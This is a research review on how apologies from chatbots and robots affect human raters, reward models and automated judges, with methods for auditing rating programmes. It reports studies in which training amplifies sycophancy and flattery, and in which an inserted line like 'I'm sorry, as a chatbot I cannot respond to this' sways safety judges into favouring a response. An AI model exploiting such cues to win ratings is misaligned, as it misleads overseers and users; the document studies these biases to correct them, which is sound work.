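| Is paid to judge | Smaller | Moderate for judges, weak for contractors |
| Compares two responses that are otherwise nearly equal | Larger | Weak to moderate: consistent results, but mostly from automated judges |
| Compares two responses that disagree on the facts | Smaller | Weak: inferred from how people value goods |
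| Sees many similar apologies | Unclear: less credit for an apology, but perhaps a penalty for leaving it out | Weak: evidence from public apologies, Uber riders and judges |
| Knows the speaker is a machine | Unclear | Weak: the older research is almost all about apologies from people |

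## How people rate apologies from AI systems

Many experiments on apologies from chatbots, voice assistants and robots only compare one apology with another. They show which kind of apology people like best, but not how apologising compares with not apologising. Experiments that also include a version with no apology have had mixed results. People usually like a machine more when it apologises for a mistake, but they may also think it is less capable.

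### Which kind of apology people prefer

Ashktorab and colleagues showed 162 online participants conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user called Alice. In each, the chatbot made one of three mistakes. It got the time of her restaurant reservation wrong, cited an article that didn't exist, or suggested nursing and teaching when she said she liked solving problems and working in teams. Alice pointed out the problem, and the participant chose between two replies. Each reply opened with a rote, explanatory or empathic apology and then gave the same correction.

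Each participant made nine choices, comparing every pair of apologies for every mistake. The researchers ranked the apologies with the Bradley-Terry model. Because each ranking involved three comparisons, they treated a difference as significant only if its p-value was below about 0.017.

| Mistake | Order of preference | Significant differences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong reservation time | Explanatory, empathic, rote | All three |
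| Biased career advice | Empathic, explanatory, rote | Empathic beat both of the others |
| Invented citation | Explanatory, empathic, rote | None |
| All mistakes together | Explanatory, empathic, rote | All three |

The most common reason for choosing an explanatory apology was that it explained something (51%). Of the people who chose an empathic apology, 26% mentioned that the reply recognised the effect of the error, and 25% that it was warm and sincere. Of those who chose a rote apology, 61% liked that it was short and direct.

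People who rejected an explanatory apology most often said it contained unnecessary information (19%) or made excuses (12%). Unnecessary information was also the main complaint about empathic apologies (14%), and a few people found them patronising or grovelling. Hardly anyone gave a chatbot's greater intelligence as a reason for preferring its apology. That doesn't rule out a halo effect, since people may not notice when one impression influences another.

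When the chatbot attributed its biased career advice to stereotypes in its training data, some participants thought it was shifting the blame. Others didn't think it owed Alice an apology at all. After inventing a citation, the chatbot explained that it writes from patterns in its training data without checking facts. This is honest, but it also gives the user a reason to doubt the new citation that follows, which may be why the explanatory apology had no clear advantage there.

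Participants who enjoyed casual chats with chatbots were more likely to choose empathic apologies, and those who didn't were more likely to choose rote ones. Esterwood and Robert, in *Having the Right Attitude*, likewise propose that people's attitudes towards robots affect how well a robot can repair their trust. Surprisingly, Ashktorab's participants were more likely to choose empathic apologies if they thought chatbots had less capacity to think and feel. The odds rose by about 16% for each point lower on the seven-point scale. Raters who don't believe a chatbot has feelings may therefore still reward it for expressing them.

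These results don't show whether any of the apologies was better than none, because both replies always contained one. People might have rated a correction without an apology lowest, or those who wanted a short answer might have preferred it to the rote apology. *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust* (2026) has the same limitation, because every participant receives either a humorous or a generic apology from a robot that sorts boxes.

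The preferred apologies were also longer. For the wrong reservation time, the reply had 11 words with a rote apology, 23 with an empathic one and 27 with an explanatory one, and preference rose in the same order. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the explanatory apology for the biased advice was the longest of the three but was less preferred than the empathic one, and the longer apologies for the invented citation had no clear advantage over "I'm sorry". A programme whose raters preferred explanatory apologies would still need to check whether the raters simply preferred more text.

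### Apologising compared with saying nothing

Harland and colleagues reviewed 85 articles on apologies from AI systems, 66 of which report research with human participants. The most direct comparisons change only one word. In experiments by Kraus and colleagues and by Pompe and colleagues, people reported more trust in a system when its error message included "sorry", such as "Sorry, an error occurred", than when the message left the word out.

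Results were less consistent when apologies were compared with messages that denied responsibility. In some experiments, people preferred the apology, while in others there was no significant difference. In four of the studies that asked for comments, some participants objected to a machine saying sorry at all.

Cameron, de Saille and colleagues (2021), in *The effect of social-cognitive recovery strategies on likability, capability and trust*, measured several reactions to the same apology. They showed 326 people a video of a robot guiding someone through a university building. The robot led the person out of the lift on the wrong floor, looked around briefly and went back. It apologised in half the videos, and all the videos ended with it reaching the right room.

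| Rating | No apology | Apology | Difference in standard deviations |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Likability (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 3.67 | +0.39 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | 3.81 | 3.56 | −0.39 |
| Trust in the robot's performance (1 to 7) | 5.30 | 4.96 | −0.39 |
| Intention to use the robot (1 to 7) | 4.24 | 4.57 | +0.24 |

All four differences are statistically significant. The apology had no significant effect on how honest, loyal and honourable people thought the robot was.

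Ratings for capability fell by as much as ratings for likability rose, whereas a halo effect would have raised both. Cameron and colleagues had expected the two to diverge because psychologists distinguish between judgments of warmth and judgments of competence, and an apology mainly expresses warmth. According to Harland and colleagues, Cameron's group also argued that an apology draws attention to the mistake. The same effect may explain why customers reacted badly to apologies for slightly late food deliveries, although those customers liked the company less as well.

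In half of the videos with the apology and half of those without it, the robot also explained how it could tell that it was on the wrong floor. This raised its capability rating from 3.60 to 3.78, and the apology's effect was not significantly different in those videos. If the two effects add up, a robot that apologised and showed that it understood its mistake would lose only about 0.07 points for capability and still gain 0.29 for likability. A chatbot might get a similar benefit from saying what it got wrong, as long as this didn't sound like an excuse.

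The participants in this experiment watched a mistake that happened to somebody else, so they were in much the same position as a contractor who reads other people's conversations. The experiment is a weaker guide to how people judge written answers. The researchers excluded 223 of the 549 people who responded, mainly because they hadn't answered any questions.

Earlier experiments had mixed results on whether an apology makes a robot seem more or less capable. Cameron and colleagues cite one from 2014 in which an apology also made a robot seem more likeable but less capable. *Owning Mistakes Sincerely* (Mahmood, Fung and colleagues, 2022) describes another in which people rated a robot higher on both competence and trust when it apologised for bringing the wrong drink. The robot also explained that it had thought the drink was Coke, which may have contributed to the higher ratings.

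Mahmood and colleagues tested how the wording of an apology matters by asking 37 people to order goods from five simulated voice assistants. Each assistant confused two meanings of a word, such as a hair bow and an archery bow, and then found the right item on the second attempt. One never apologised. The other four apologised either seriously or jokingly, and either took the blame or said the engineering team must have made an error.

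Only the serious apology that took the blame made an assistant significantly more likeable than no apology (4.26 out of 5, compared with 3.81). The other three apologies averaged between 3.49 and 3.68 for likeability, but none was significantly worse than no apology. People were significantly less willing to use the assistant that apologised seriously and blamed the engineers (3.24) than the one that didn't apologise (3.81).

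None of the apologies significantly increased how intelligent people thought the assistant was, compared with no apology. In the serious apology where the assistant took the blame, it also admitted that it sometimes has trouble with words that sound alike, which could have cancelled out a gain. All four apologies gave some explanation of this kind, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of "sorry". It suggests that a programme should treat "I'm sorry, I misread the date" and "I'm sorry, my training data was wrong" as different apologies.

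A correction may also improve people's opinion of a chatbot without an apology. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a chatbot kept its reputation for expertise and trustworthiness when it corrected its own error. When a web page or another chatbot made the correction, people learned the right answer just as well but thought less of the original chatbot. The experiment varied who made the correction, so it doesn't show how much an apology would have added. If raters prefer an apologetic correction to an uncorrected answer, they may be responding to the correction rather than the apology.

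### Hostile messages after an apology

In records of real conversations, apologies seem to annoy people. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) covers 777,453 English conversations from April to August 2023. Most of the models were much weaker than today's, and many users were testing them or trying to get round their restrictions.

The researchers searched for hostile messages using a list of phrases that covered insults, threats and attempts to override a model's rules. They also used OpenAI's moderation system, which labels toxic content whether or not the user is attacking the model. They then looked at 721,020 cases in which a user wrote another message after a model's reply.

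| Previous reply | Next message matched the phrase list | Moderation system flagged the next message for harassment or hate |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Contained an apology | 3.16% | 1.73% |
| Contained no apology | 1.66% | 0.64% |

Measured by the phrase list, that is about 15 extra hostile messages per 1,000 apologies. The odds of a hostile message were nearly twice as high after an apology (odds ratio 1.94). The ratio fell to 1.56 when the researchers adjusted for refusals, hedging, reply length, message position, and conversation length. In separate analyses of 23 models, the association was positive in 20 and statistically significant in 13.

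Matches on the phrase "stop apologizing" don't account for the result. The phrase list counts it as hostile, so an apology could lead to a match just by giving the user something to object to. But the odds ratio rose slightly, to 1.69, when the researchers left out the category containing that phrase and two others that often flagged harmless messages.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that users get angry when a model apologises instead of helping. An automated judge checked 60 replies that their software had marked as apologies and found that 53 were apologies. Of these, 30 (56.6%) only deflected the request, by refusing it or not really answering. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be from 43% to 69%, and the replies came from the first 2% of the dataset. Even so, the explanation is consistent with Alnasser and colleagues' finding that many apologetic replies keep the claim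 the user disputed.

Something other than the apology may make users hostile. A bad answer can both lead a model to apologise and anger the user. The user can also be angry before the apology, since models apologise more often when a user objects strongly.

The researchers tried to account for earlier anger by adjusting for whether the user's previous message was hostile. This reduced the odds ratio from 1.56 to 1.25 with the phrase list, and from 2.19 to 1.64 with the moderation labels. An association remained, but the adjustment covers only hostility that the software detected. A user who had written "No, that's wrong again" would count as calm. Zeng and colleagues do not claim that apologies cause hostility, and say a randomised experiment would be needed to find out.

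When models were compared with one another, however, the relation was reversed. Across 24 models, those that apologised more tended to receive fewer hostile messages after their replies, with a correlation of −0.47. Both findings can be true, as an invented example shows. Suppose model A apologises in 20% of its replies, and users are hostile after 1% of those apologies and 0.5% of its other replies. Model B apologises in 5% of its replies, and users are hostile after 4% of those apologies and 2% of its other replies. For both models, hostility is twice as common after an apology, but users are hostile after 0.6% of all model A's replies and 2.1% of all model B's.

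In the real data, better-trained models may have both apologised more and annoyed people less. Zeng and colleagues suggest that such models also attracted calmer users, but their own figures give this little support. A model's apology rate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how often users were hostile in their first message, before the model had replied.

A rating programme could misjudge the effect of apologies from its own records. Apologies might look harmful if it compared responses with and without them, because apologies often follow errors, or helpful if it compared whole models, because good models apologise more. Hostile messages are also a poor substitute for ratings. Around 97% of the messages that followed an apology didn't match the phrase list, and the users who sent them could have liked, disliked or ignored the apology.

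### Sounding unsure

An apology could also lower a rating by making the answer sound less certain. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provides evidence for this from an older experiment on tone. The researchers gave several models hidden instructions to answer either with caution and uncertainty or with great authority. Paid raters then marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked some themselves. The table leaves out answers that raters marked as refusals.

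| Tone of the answers | Raters found factual errors in | Researchers found factual errors in | Raters' figure as a share of the researchers' |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

Cautious answers had the fewest errors, probably because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but raters reported the most errors in them. Assertive answers had the most errors, and raters missed nearly all of them. Raters were supposed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but confident wording seems to have convinced many that they didn't need to.

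If "I'm sorry" makes an answer sound hesitant, raters may look harder for errors in it. Their accuracy ratings would then go down, but the ratings might also be more correct. The lower ratings would show a bias against apologies if raters also became suspicious of right answers, or if they checked only the apologetic response in a pair and missed errors in the other.

Hosking and colleagues didn't test apologies, and a single "sorry" is probably a much weaker signal of uncertainty than a whole answer in an uncertain tone. "I'm sorry, I gave you the wrong time. The museum closes at five" leaves no doubt about the new time. "I'm sorry if I've misunderstood, but I believe it closes at five" is more likely to have the effect of an uncertain tone, though the hedging may matter more than the apology.

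Another part of the experiment found what looks like a halo effect. The researchers sometimes showed raters an answer that the model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, even though the mismatch didn't affect its accuracy. A rater who takes an apology as a sign of a poor response might also mark the response down for accuracy.

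### Sounding like a refusal

Raters may also associate "I'm sorry" with refusals. Hosking and colleagues asked one group to score 900 answers from 1 to 5 for overall quality and another group to mark ten kinds of error in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score more than any other error, and much more than getting a fact wrong. The instructions for marking errors used "I'm sorry, I can't help you with that" as an example of a refusal. Raters who learn from examples like this could start to see an opening apology as a bad sign.

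A rater who reads the whole response should rarely make this mistake. Refusals were the easiest error to recognise in the experiment, with an agreement score of 0.94, compared with 0.64 for factual errors. The risk is greater when useful help follows the apology, as it can in OpenAI's safe completions, because the rater may judge that help less generously.

In the 2023 conversations, the odds of a hostile message from the user were also about twice as high after a refusal, even when Zeng and colleagues controlled for any apology in it. But apologies were about as strongly associated with hostility when the researchers excluded replies that their software had marked as refusals, so refusals alone don't explain the association.

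Neither set of results shows whether a refusal is better with or without an apology. To find out, researchers would have to compare "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" with "I can't help with that". The apology might make little difference to a refused user. It could also soften the refusal, or it could seem insincere, like the apologies that came with unfairly low offers of money.

Asking raters whether a refusal was right might matter more than how the refusal is worded. Raters in this experiment were told to penalise refusals only if the request was reasonable. Raters who ignore that condition and mark down every response that looks like a refusal will also mark down a polite refusal of a dangerous request.

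### The likely direction and size of the effect

A short apology that accepts responsibility for a real mistake will probably raise ratings for tone. It increased likability by about 0.4 standard deviations in the experiment with the guide robot and 0.5 in the one with the voice assistants. With an effect of 0.4, a random person who saw the apology would like the machine more than a random person who didn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the apology had no effect.

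Ratings for accuracy and competence are more likely to stay the same or fall. The guide robot's apology lowered its capability rating by about 0.4 standard deviations, and the voice assistants' apologies made no clear difference to their perceived intelligence. The main evidence against this comes from the robot that brought the wrong drink, whose apology came with an explanation.

Overall preference combines these reactions, so I expect a small positive effect after a real mistake. The closest measure is people's willingness to use the guide robot, which rose by 0.24 standard deviations, with a wide 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.46. By the same conversion as before, 0.24 corresponds to a preference of about 57%, though the preference could be much stronger in side-by-side comparisons.

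An apology is more likely to lower overall preference if it blames someone else, replaces an answer or admits to a mistake that the model didn't make. Blaming the engineers reduced willingness to use the voice assistant by 0.57 points on a five-point scale, more than taking the blame raised likability. A programme that mixes these cases, or collects only overall preferences, could find an average effect near zero even though apologies changed many of its ratings.

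## What reward models and automated judges do with apologies

The apology effect can grow both when a reward model learns from raters' choices and when developers train a chatbot on the reward model's scores. Automated judges may also have their own apology effect, which may differ from that of human raters.

### How a small preference grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes a habit more common. They studied sycophancy, by which they mean agreeing with a user's false belief, but the mathematics applies to any feature that a response either has or lacks. For apologies, the result at the ideal end point of training can be written as:

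$$\text{odds of an apology after training} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{M_{\text{apology}}}{M_{\text{no apology}}}$$

Each M is the average of e<sup>r/τ</sup> over the starting model's responses of that kind to one prompt, where r is the reward score and τ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting model. Apologies become more common when apologetic responses have the higher average. A few high-scoring responses can dominate this average, especially when τ is small, because the exponential grows quickly.

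Whether apologies become more or less common can therefore depend on how hard the developers train. Suppose all the responses without an apology are equally good. Of the responses with an apology, 90% are ordinary answers that beat the unapologetic ones 60% of the time, and 10% are needless refusals that win only 1% of the time. The apologetic responses win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average score is about 0.1 points lower because the refusals lose so heavily. Very weak training would make apologies slightly rarer. With stronger training, at τ = 0.1, the refusals almost disappear and the apologetic answers multiply, so the share of responses with an apology rises from 10% to about 85% despite their lower average score.

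Developers can also use a reward model without training the chatbot further. In this method, called best-of-N, the chatbot writes several responses and the one with the highest score is kept. If the responses are equally good, but a tenth of them apologise and the reward model scores those even slightly higher, the highest-scoring of 16 responses will contain an apology 81% of the time.

To test their theory, Shapira and colleagues used questions where a user had suggested a wrong answer or disputed the model's first answer. They generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user for each question, then scored them with public reward models. Agreeing earned the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Best-of-N selection made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts.

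The experiment didn't involve apologies, but apologising for a correct answer is a way of agreeing with a mistaken user. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt rates the responses, since that person may share the mistaken belief. If they are right, users who rate their own conversations would encourage false admissions of error more than outside contractors would.

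### Learning a cue that raters never valued

A reward model can favour apologies even if raters ignore them. Suppose raters compare a refusal with a harmful answer and always choose the refusal, purely because it is safer. Nine in ten refusals open with an apology, but only one in twenty harmful answers does. When just one of the two responses has an apology, raters choose that response 99% of the time. A reward model that could detect apologies but not refusals would give an apology about 5 points. One that could also detect refusals would give the apology little or no credit.

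Reward models can also end up penalizing apologies. On harmless requests, raters usually prefer an answer to a refusal, so "I'm sorry" appears more often in the responses they reject. A reward model trained mostly on such requests might give a lower score to a useful answer that happens to open with an apology. The mix of training prompts could therefore determine whether apologies raise or lower scores.

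There is some evidence that reward models rely on cues in this way. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained 25 small reward models on PRISM and 25 on a second dataset of people's choices, leaving out a different group of users each time. They then compared how well the models predicted choices that were in their training data and choices that weren't. On pairs outside their training data, the models relied too heavily on simple features such as length and whether the response complied with the request. The models could predict that a rater would prefer a refusal or a short answer mainly when that choice had been in their training data.

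In PRISM, which has responses from 21 chatbots, the strongest influence on the reward models' scores was which chatbot had written the response. The models' input didn't include this information, so they must have picked it up from each chatbot's style. If a popular chatbot apologised often, high scores due to its other strengths could be attributed to its apologies. Verhoeven and colleagues caution that their results are associations and don't establish what happens inside a reward model.

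Measuring how often a reward model agrees with raters may not expose the problem, because the model can reach the right verdict by relying on a misleading cue. *R-Align* (2026) examines reward models that write out their reasons and calls a right verdict with a wrong reason "spurious correctness". Chatbots trained on those models' verdicts got worse when spurious correctness was common.

### Eleven judges and an apologetic refusal

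The most direct test of how apologies affect automated judges is in *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025). They collected responses to 576 prompts about harmful subjects such as misinformation and self-harm, and asked 11 language models to pick the safer of two responses or call a tie.

In the first test, the judges compared a response with a copy that had an apology added at the start. The texts were otherwise identical, so the correct verdict was always a tie. The researchers presented each pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first or second position. In the second test, which was closer to ordinary use, the judges compared responses from two different chatbots, and the researchers measured how much one chatbot's win rate changed when all its responses began with the apology.

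The table gives the net preference for the apologetic copy, which is the percentage of verdicts for it minus the percentage against it. It also shows how often each judge agreed with trained human annotators about the original responses.

| Judge | Net preference for the apologetic copy | Change in a chatbot's win rate (points) | Agreement with people |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | 67% |
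| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 | 68% |
| GPT-4o mini | 76 | 12 | 69% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48 | 12 | 66% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | 4 | 70% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 40 | 5 | 65% |
| Mistral Large | 39 | 1 | 68% |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | 62% |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 62% |

Nine of the 11 judges strongly favoured the apologetic copy. The effect was much smaller when they compared real chatbots, whose responses differed in more important ways, but a 15-point shift could still reverse a ranking by raising a win rate from 45% to 60%. A judge's rate of agreement with people poorly predicted whether the apology would sway it. Command R Plus correctly called a tie nearly every time, yet it had one of the two lowest agreement rates.

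The inserted sentence, "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this," is a refusal as well as an apology, and the response that follows contradicts it. The words "I cannot respond" may have affected the judges' ratings, and "I'm sorry" alone might have had no effect. The experiment gives stronger evidence that an apologetic opening can lead automated judges to wrongly rate a response as safe than that these judges reward courtesy.

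This evidence also comes only from older automated judges, the newest of which dates from July 2024. The human annotators never rated the altered copies, so the results don't show how people would rate them.

### What juries fixed

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also combined judges into juries that decided by majority vote. One jury contained the larger model from each of the five families, and another contained the smaller ones. For the third, they chose Command R Plus for its resistance to irrelevant wording, and Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B for their agreement with people and their opposite position biases.

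This third jury was the least affected by irrelevant wording in both tests, and it agreed with people 70% of the time, about as often as the best single judge. But it was still sensitive to the apology and to the order of the responses.

The individual scores suggest why the bias towards the apology was hard to remove by majority vote. Voting cancels a bias only if the jurors lean in different directions, and two of these three favoured the apologetic copy, by 46 and 66 points. Among all 11 judges, only Command R clearly favoured the copy without the apology, so adding more judges from the same list would mostly have added votes for the apology.

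### Newer judges

Tests published in 2026 suggest that the effect varies widely and that some judges are fairly resistant. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested eight safety judges and found that adding irrelevant wording barely changed the verdicts of most but often changed those of a few. Telling one vulnerable judge to grade only the content reduced the largest effect on its verdicts about tenfold. The judges were mostly small or mid-sized models, so these results may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

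In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested emotional tone more generally. They took pairs of responses that people had compared, added emotional wording to the worse response and removed it from the better one. They then counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong.

Seven reward models changed between 4.7% and 14.9% of their correct verdicts in response to tone. Training a model specifically for judging doesn't guarantee that it will resist tone. Prometheus 7B, which was trained this way, changed 51.4% of its correct verdicts, while general-purpose models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet (5.5%) and Kimi K2 (3.0%) changed far fewer.

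These percentages probably overstate the bias, because some verdicts would change after any rewrite. Across all 12 biases in the benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right. Emotional wording covers far more than apologies. In the benchmark's example, the correct answer begins with "Regrettably" and the wrong one is "wonderful and exciting", so a judge that preferred cheerful answers might well rate an apology lower.

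### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models and automated judges with people on the same pairs of responses. It covered five style features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. It did not cover apologies, but the same method could apply to them.

For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote answers to 100 questions to exaggerate the feature. It then rewrote each result to remove the feature, so that both versions were GPT-4o rewrites. Four reward models and three automated judges chose between the two versions. People did too, with three human judgments per pair.

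The models preferred the exaggerated version in over 60% of cases, and their choices conflicted with the human majority in about 40%. Random choices would conflict about half the time. Some of the conflict arises because people often disagreed with each other, but the models also leaned in a consistent direction. For example, people preferred the longer version 34% of the time, while the reward models preferred it 60% of the time.

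When the researchers varied only the amount of jargon, people chose the version with more of it 21% of the time, while the reward models chose it 47% of the time. The reward models' training data partly explain this gap. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from that data, when only one response used jargon, people had chosen it 54% of the time, possibly because of its other qualities. An apology that often appears in good responses could mislead a reward model in the same way.

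To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for training pairs in which neither response showed the feature. They added it to the response people had rejected and left the preferred response unchanged. They then retrained the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these counterfactual pairs per feature, sometimes adding ordinary examples.

Average conflict with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often the models and people chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The results varied a good deal by feature.

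| Feature | Change in preference for the exaggerated version (points) | Change in conflict with people (points) | 95% range for the change in conflict |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| List formatting | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

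Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from chance, and the human judgments for vagueness came from three of the researchers. Even before retraining, the reward models' scores favored sycophancy slightly less than human judgments did, so training the models further against it was the wrong correction.

If a reward model is retrained on pairs in which the apologetic response is always the rejected one, it may learn to penalize every apology, including a condolence to a bereaved user. The retraining data would also need pairs in which an apology is appropriate and the apologetic response is preferred.

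Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward instead. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making a habit more common, which for apologies would be:

$$\text{penalty} = \tau \times \ln\left(\frac{M_{\text{apology}}}{M_{\text{no apology}}}\right)$$

If an apology adds 0.2 points to otherwise identical answers, the penalty is 0.2. If the apology lowers the score, no penalty is needed. The paper did not test the penalty in training, though it cites earlier research in which a similar one reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

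Apologies are fairly easy to detect, so penalising them is practical. But applying the same penalty to every prompt would also discourage deserved apologies, and keeping the overall apology rate at the starting model's level is only useful if that model apologised about as often as it should.

### When training rewards a pleasing tone

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering and agreeable. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that it had given too much weight to short-term preference signals. Users can like a response when they read it but be worse off for following it. The problem was flattery more than apologies, but a rater who rewards a soothing apology without checking the answer produces the same kind of training signal.

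Training a model to sound warm may also make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported in 2025 that models they trained to be warmer made more factual errors and agreed more often with users' false beliefs. The cause is disputed, as the title of *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) shows. That paper scores empathy in counselling replies separately from the correctness of medical answers, and rating programmes should likewise score tone and accuracy separately.

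## Measuring the effect in a rating programme

A programme can measure the apology effect on its own raters with minimal pairs, which are responses that are identical except for the feature under test. Existing ratings are a poor substitute because apologies so often follow mistakes, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang faced a similar problem in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, where they tried to separate the influence of length and formatting from the quality of the answers. They used past votes from a public site where people compare answers from two unnamed models. Length had the largest influence, but they caution that longer answers may also have been better in ways they hadn't measured, and they hope to run randomised trials.

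Raters' explanations aren't enough to show whether an apology affected their ratings. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) searched raters' written reasons for mentions of style, such as politeness, empathy and persuasiveness, and found them in only 5.9% of the reasons. The paper attributes this low figure to its instructions to focus on substance. That may be right, but a rater can also favour an apologetic response without mentioning the apology.

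### Making the pairs

The first step is to draw a random sample of responses from the programme's ordinary work. Someone should then label each one by occasion (a refusal, a reply to a correction, bad news or a failed task, or a reply to a user in distress) and record whether the model had made a mistake. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which proposes a way to audit raters, also separates formulaic refusals from supportive ones that acknowledge the user's feelings and suggest where to find help.

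Next, an editor makes one version of each response with an apology and one without, by deleting the apology from responses that have one and inserting one into those that don't. Deleting shows how much the apologies already in the data affect ratings, while inserting shows what a model could gain by apologising more. These two effects can differ substantially, as Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) warn in *RATE*, which describes a method for finding out what reward models respond to.

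An editor can add or remove a bare "I'm sorry" by hand. Longer apologies may need a language model to rewrite the response, and the model will probably change other things too. GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, for example, so comparing the original with the rewrite would partly measure the effect of spelling. Reber and colleagues avoid this by rewriting twice, a method Bharadwaj and colleagues later adopted. The first rewrite adds the apology and the second removes it, so the two versions being compared both have corrected spelling.

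The method assumes that the accidental changes are similar in both directions. That is doubtful for apologies, since a model that adds one might also make the rest of the answer more hesitant. Reber and colleagues tested the method on reward models rather than people, so a person should still read every pair.

Each response also needs a third version, with a neutral sentence as long as the apology:

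| Version | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Plain | "The museum closes at five." |
| Apology | "I'm very sorry about that. The museum closes at five." |
| Neutral sentence | "Here is the closing time. The museum closes at five." |

Raters should compare each version with both of the others. They might prefer the apology to the neutral sentence only because the neutral sentence is tiresome filler, in which case they will also prefer the plain version to the neutral one.

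### Showing the pairs to raters

The programme should randomise which version appears first. In a small human check reported in *Judging the Judges* (2026), one volunteer chose "Response 1" for all 30 pairs. If the apology always came first, this person would appear to prefer it every time. With random positions, such raters only add noise and pull the result towards 50%.

**Ties.** Raters should be able to call a tie, since two nearly identical responses will often deserve one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that a forced choice may not reflect any preference, and recommends offering an "unsure" option and recording how often raters use it. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that 30% to 40% of the votes in three Chatbot Arena datasets were ties. Ties were more common on very easy or highly objective questions, but hardly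 more common when the two models had similar ratings. Many questions about closing times are both easy and objective, so an audit should expect plenty of ties. If the programme's ordinary task has no tie button, some of the test pairs should also omit it, to match the format that produces the training data.

The test pairs then go into the raters' ordinary work. Hosking and colleagues similarly included responses written for a different prompt, which raters scored below the other response more than 97% of the time. An apology test is easier to spot, because few ordinary pairs differ by a single sentence. A reasonable limit is one test pair in every 20 tasks, with no rater seeing the same response twice. Raters should know in advance that some of their tasks are checks, but not what they test.

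Collecting scores for single responses also helps, though these scores may not agree with the pairwise choices. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 graduate students judged the same responses both ways, and their pairwise choices matched the preferences implied by their own single scores only 60% of the time. A programme that trains on pairwise comparisons should estimate the apology effect mainly from pairwise data.

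### Analysing the results by rater

Twenty choices by one rater provide less information than single choices by 20 raters, because each rater has a personal liking or dislike for apologies. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers clustered standard errors because treating repeated samples as independent makes results look more certain than they are. An analysis can allow for this with a model such as:

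$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta + u_i + v_j + \gamma x$$

P is the chance that rater i prefers the apologetic version of response j. β is the average effect of the apology, u<sub>i</sub> is the rater's departure from that average, and v<sub>j</sub> is the response's departure from it. The last term accounts for display order, where x is 1 when the apologetic version appears first and −1 when it appears second. *DIAL* (2026) notes that statisticians have long added display order to the Bradley-Terry model in this way. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) likewise uses separate terms for the annotator and the conversation when analysing scores.

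The spread of u<sub>i</sub> matters as much as the average. If raters choose the apology 56% of the time, they may all lean slightly towards it, or 12% of them may choose it every time while the rest are indifferent. A programme could deal with the second case by talking to those few raters. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) compute a separate ranking of models for each of 115 active Chatbot Arena users. In an audit with 20 pairs per rater, however, each rater's percentage is uncertain by about 22 points either way, so only extreme raters will stand out.

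### Crossing the apology with correctness

Minimal pairs show whether an apology can make raters prefer one of two equally good answers. To find out whether an apology can make up for a wrong answer, the programme needs correct and incorrect answers, each written once with an apology and once with a neutral sentence. For example, an assistant may have said that a museum closes at four, and the user has just pointed out the mistake. The correct reply gives the closing time as five, and the incorrect one gives it as six. An apology for the first mistake makes sense in both.

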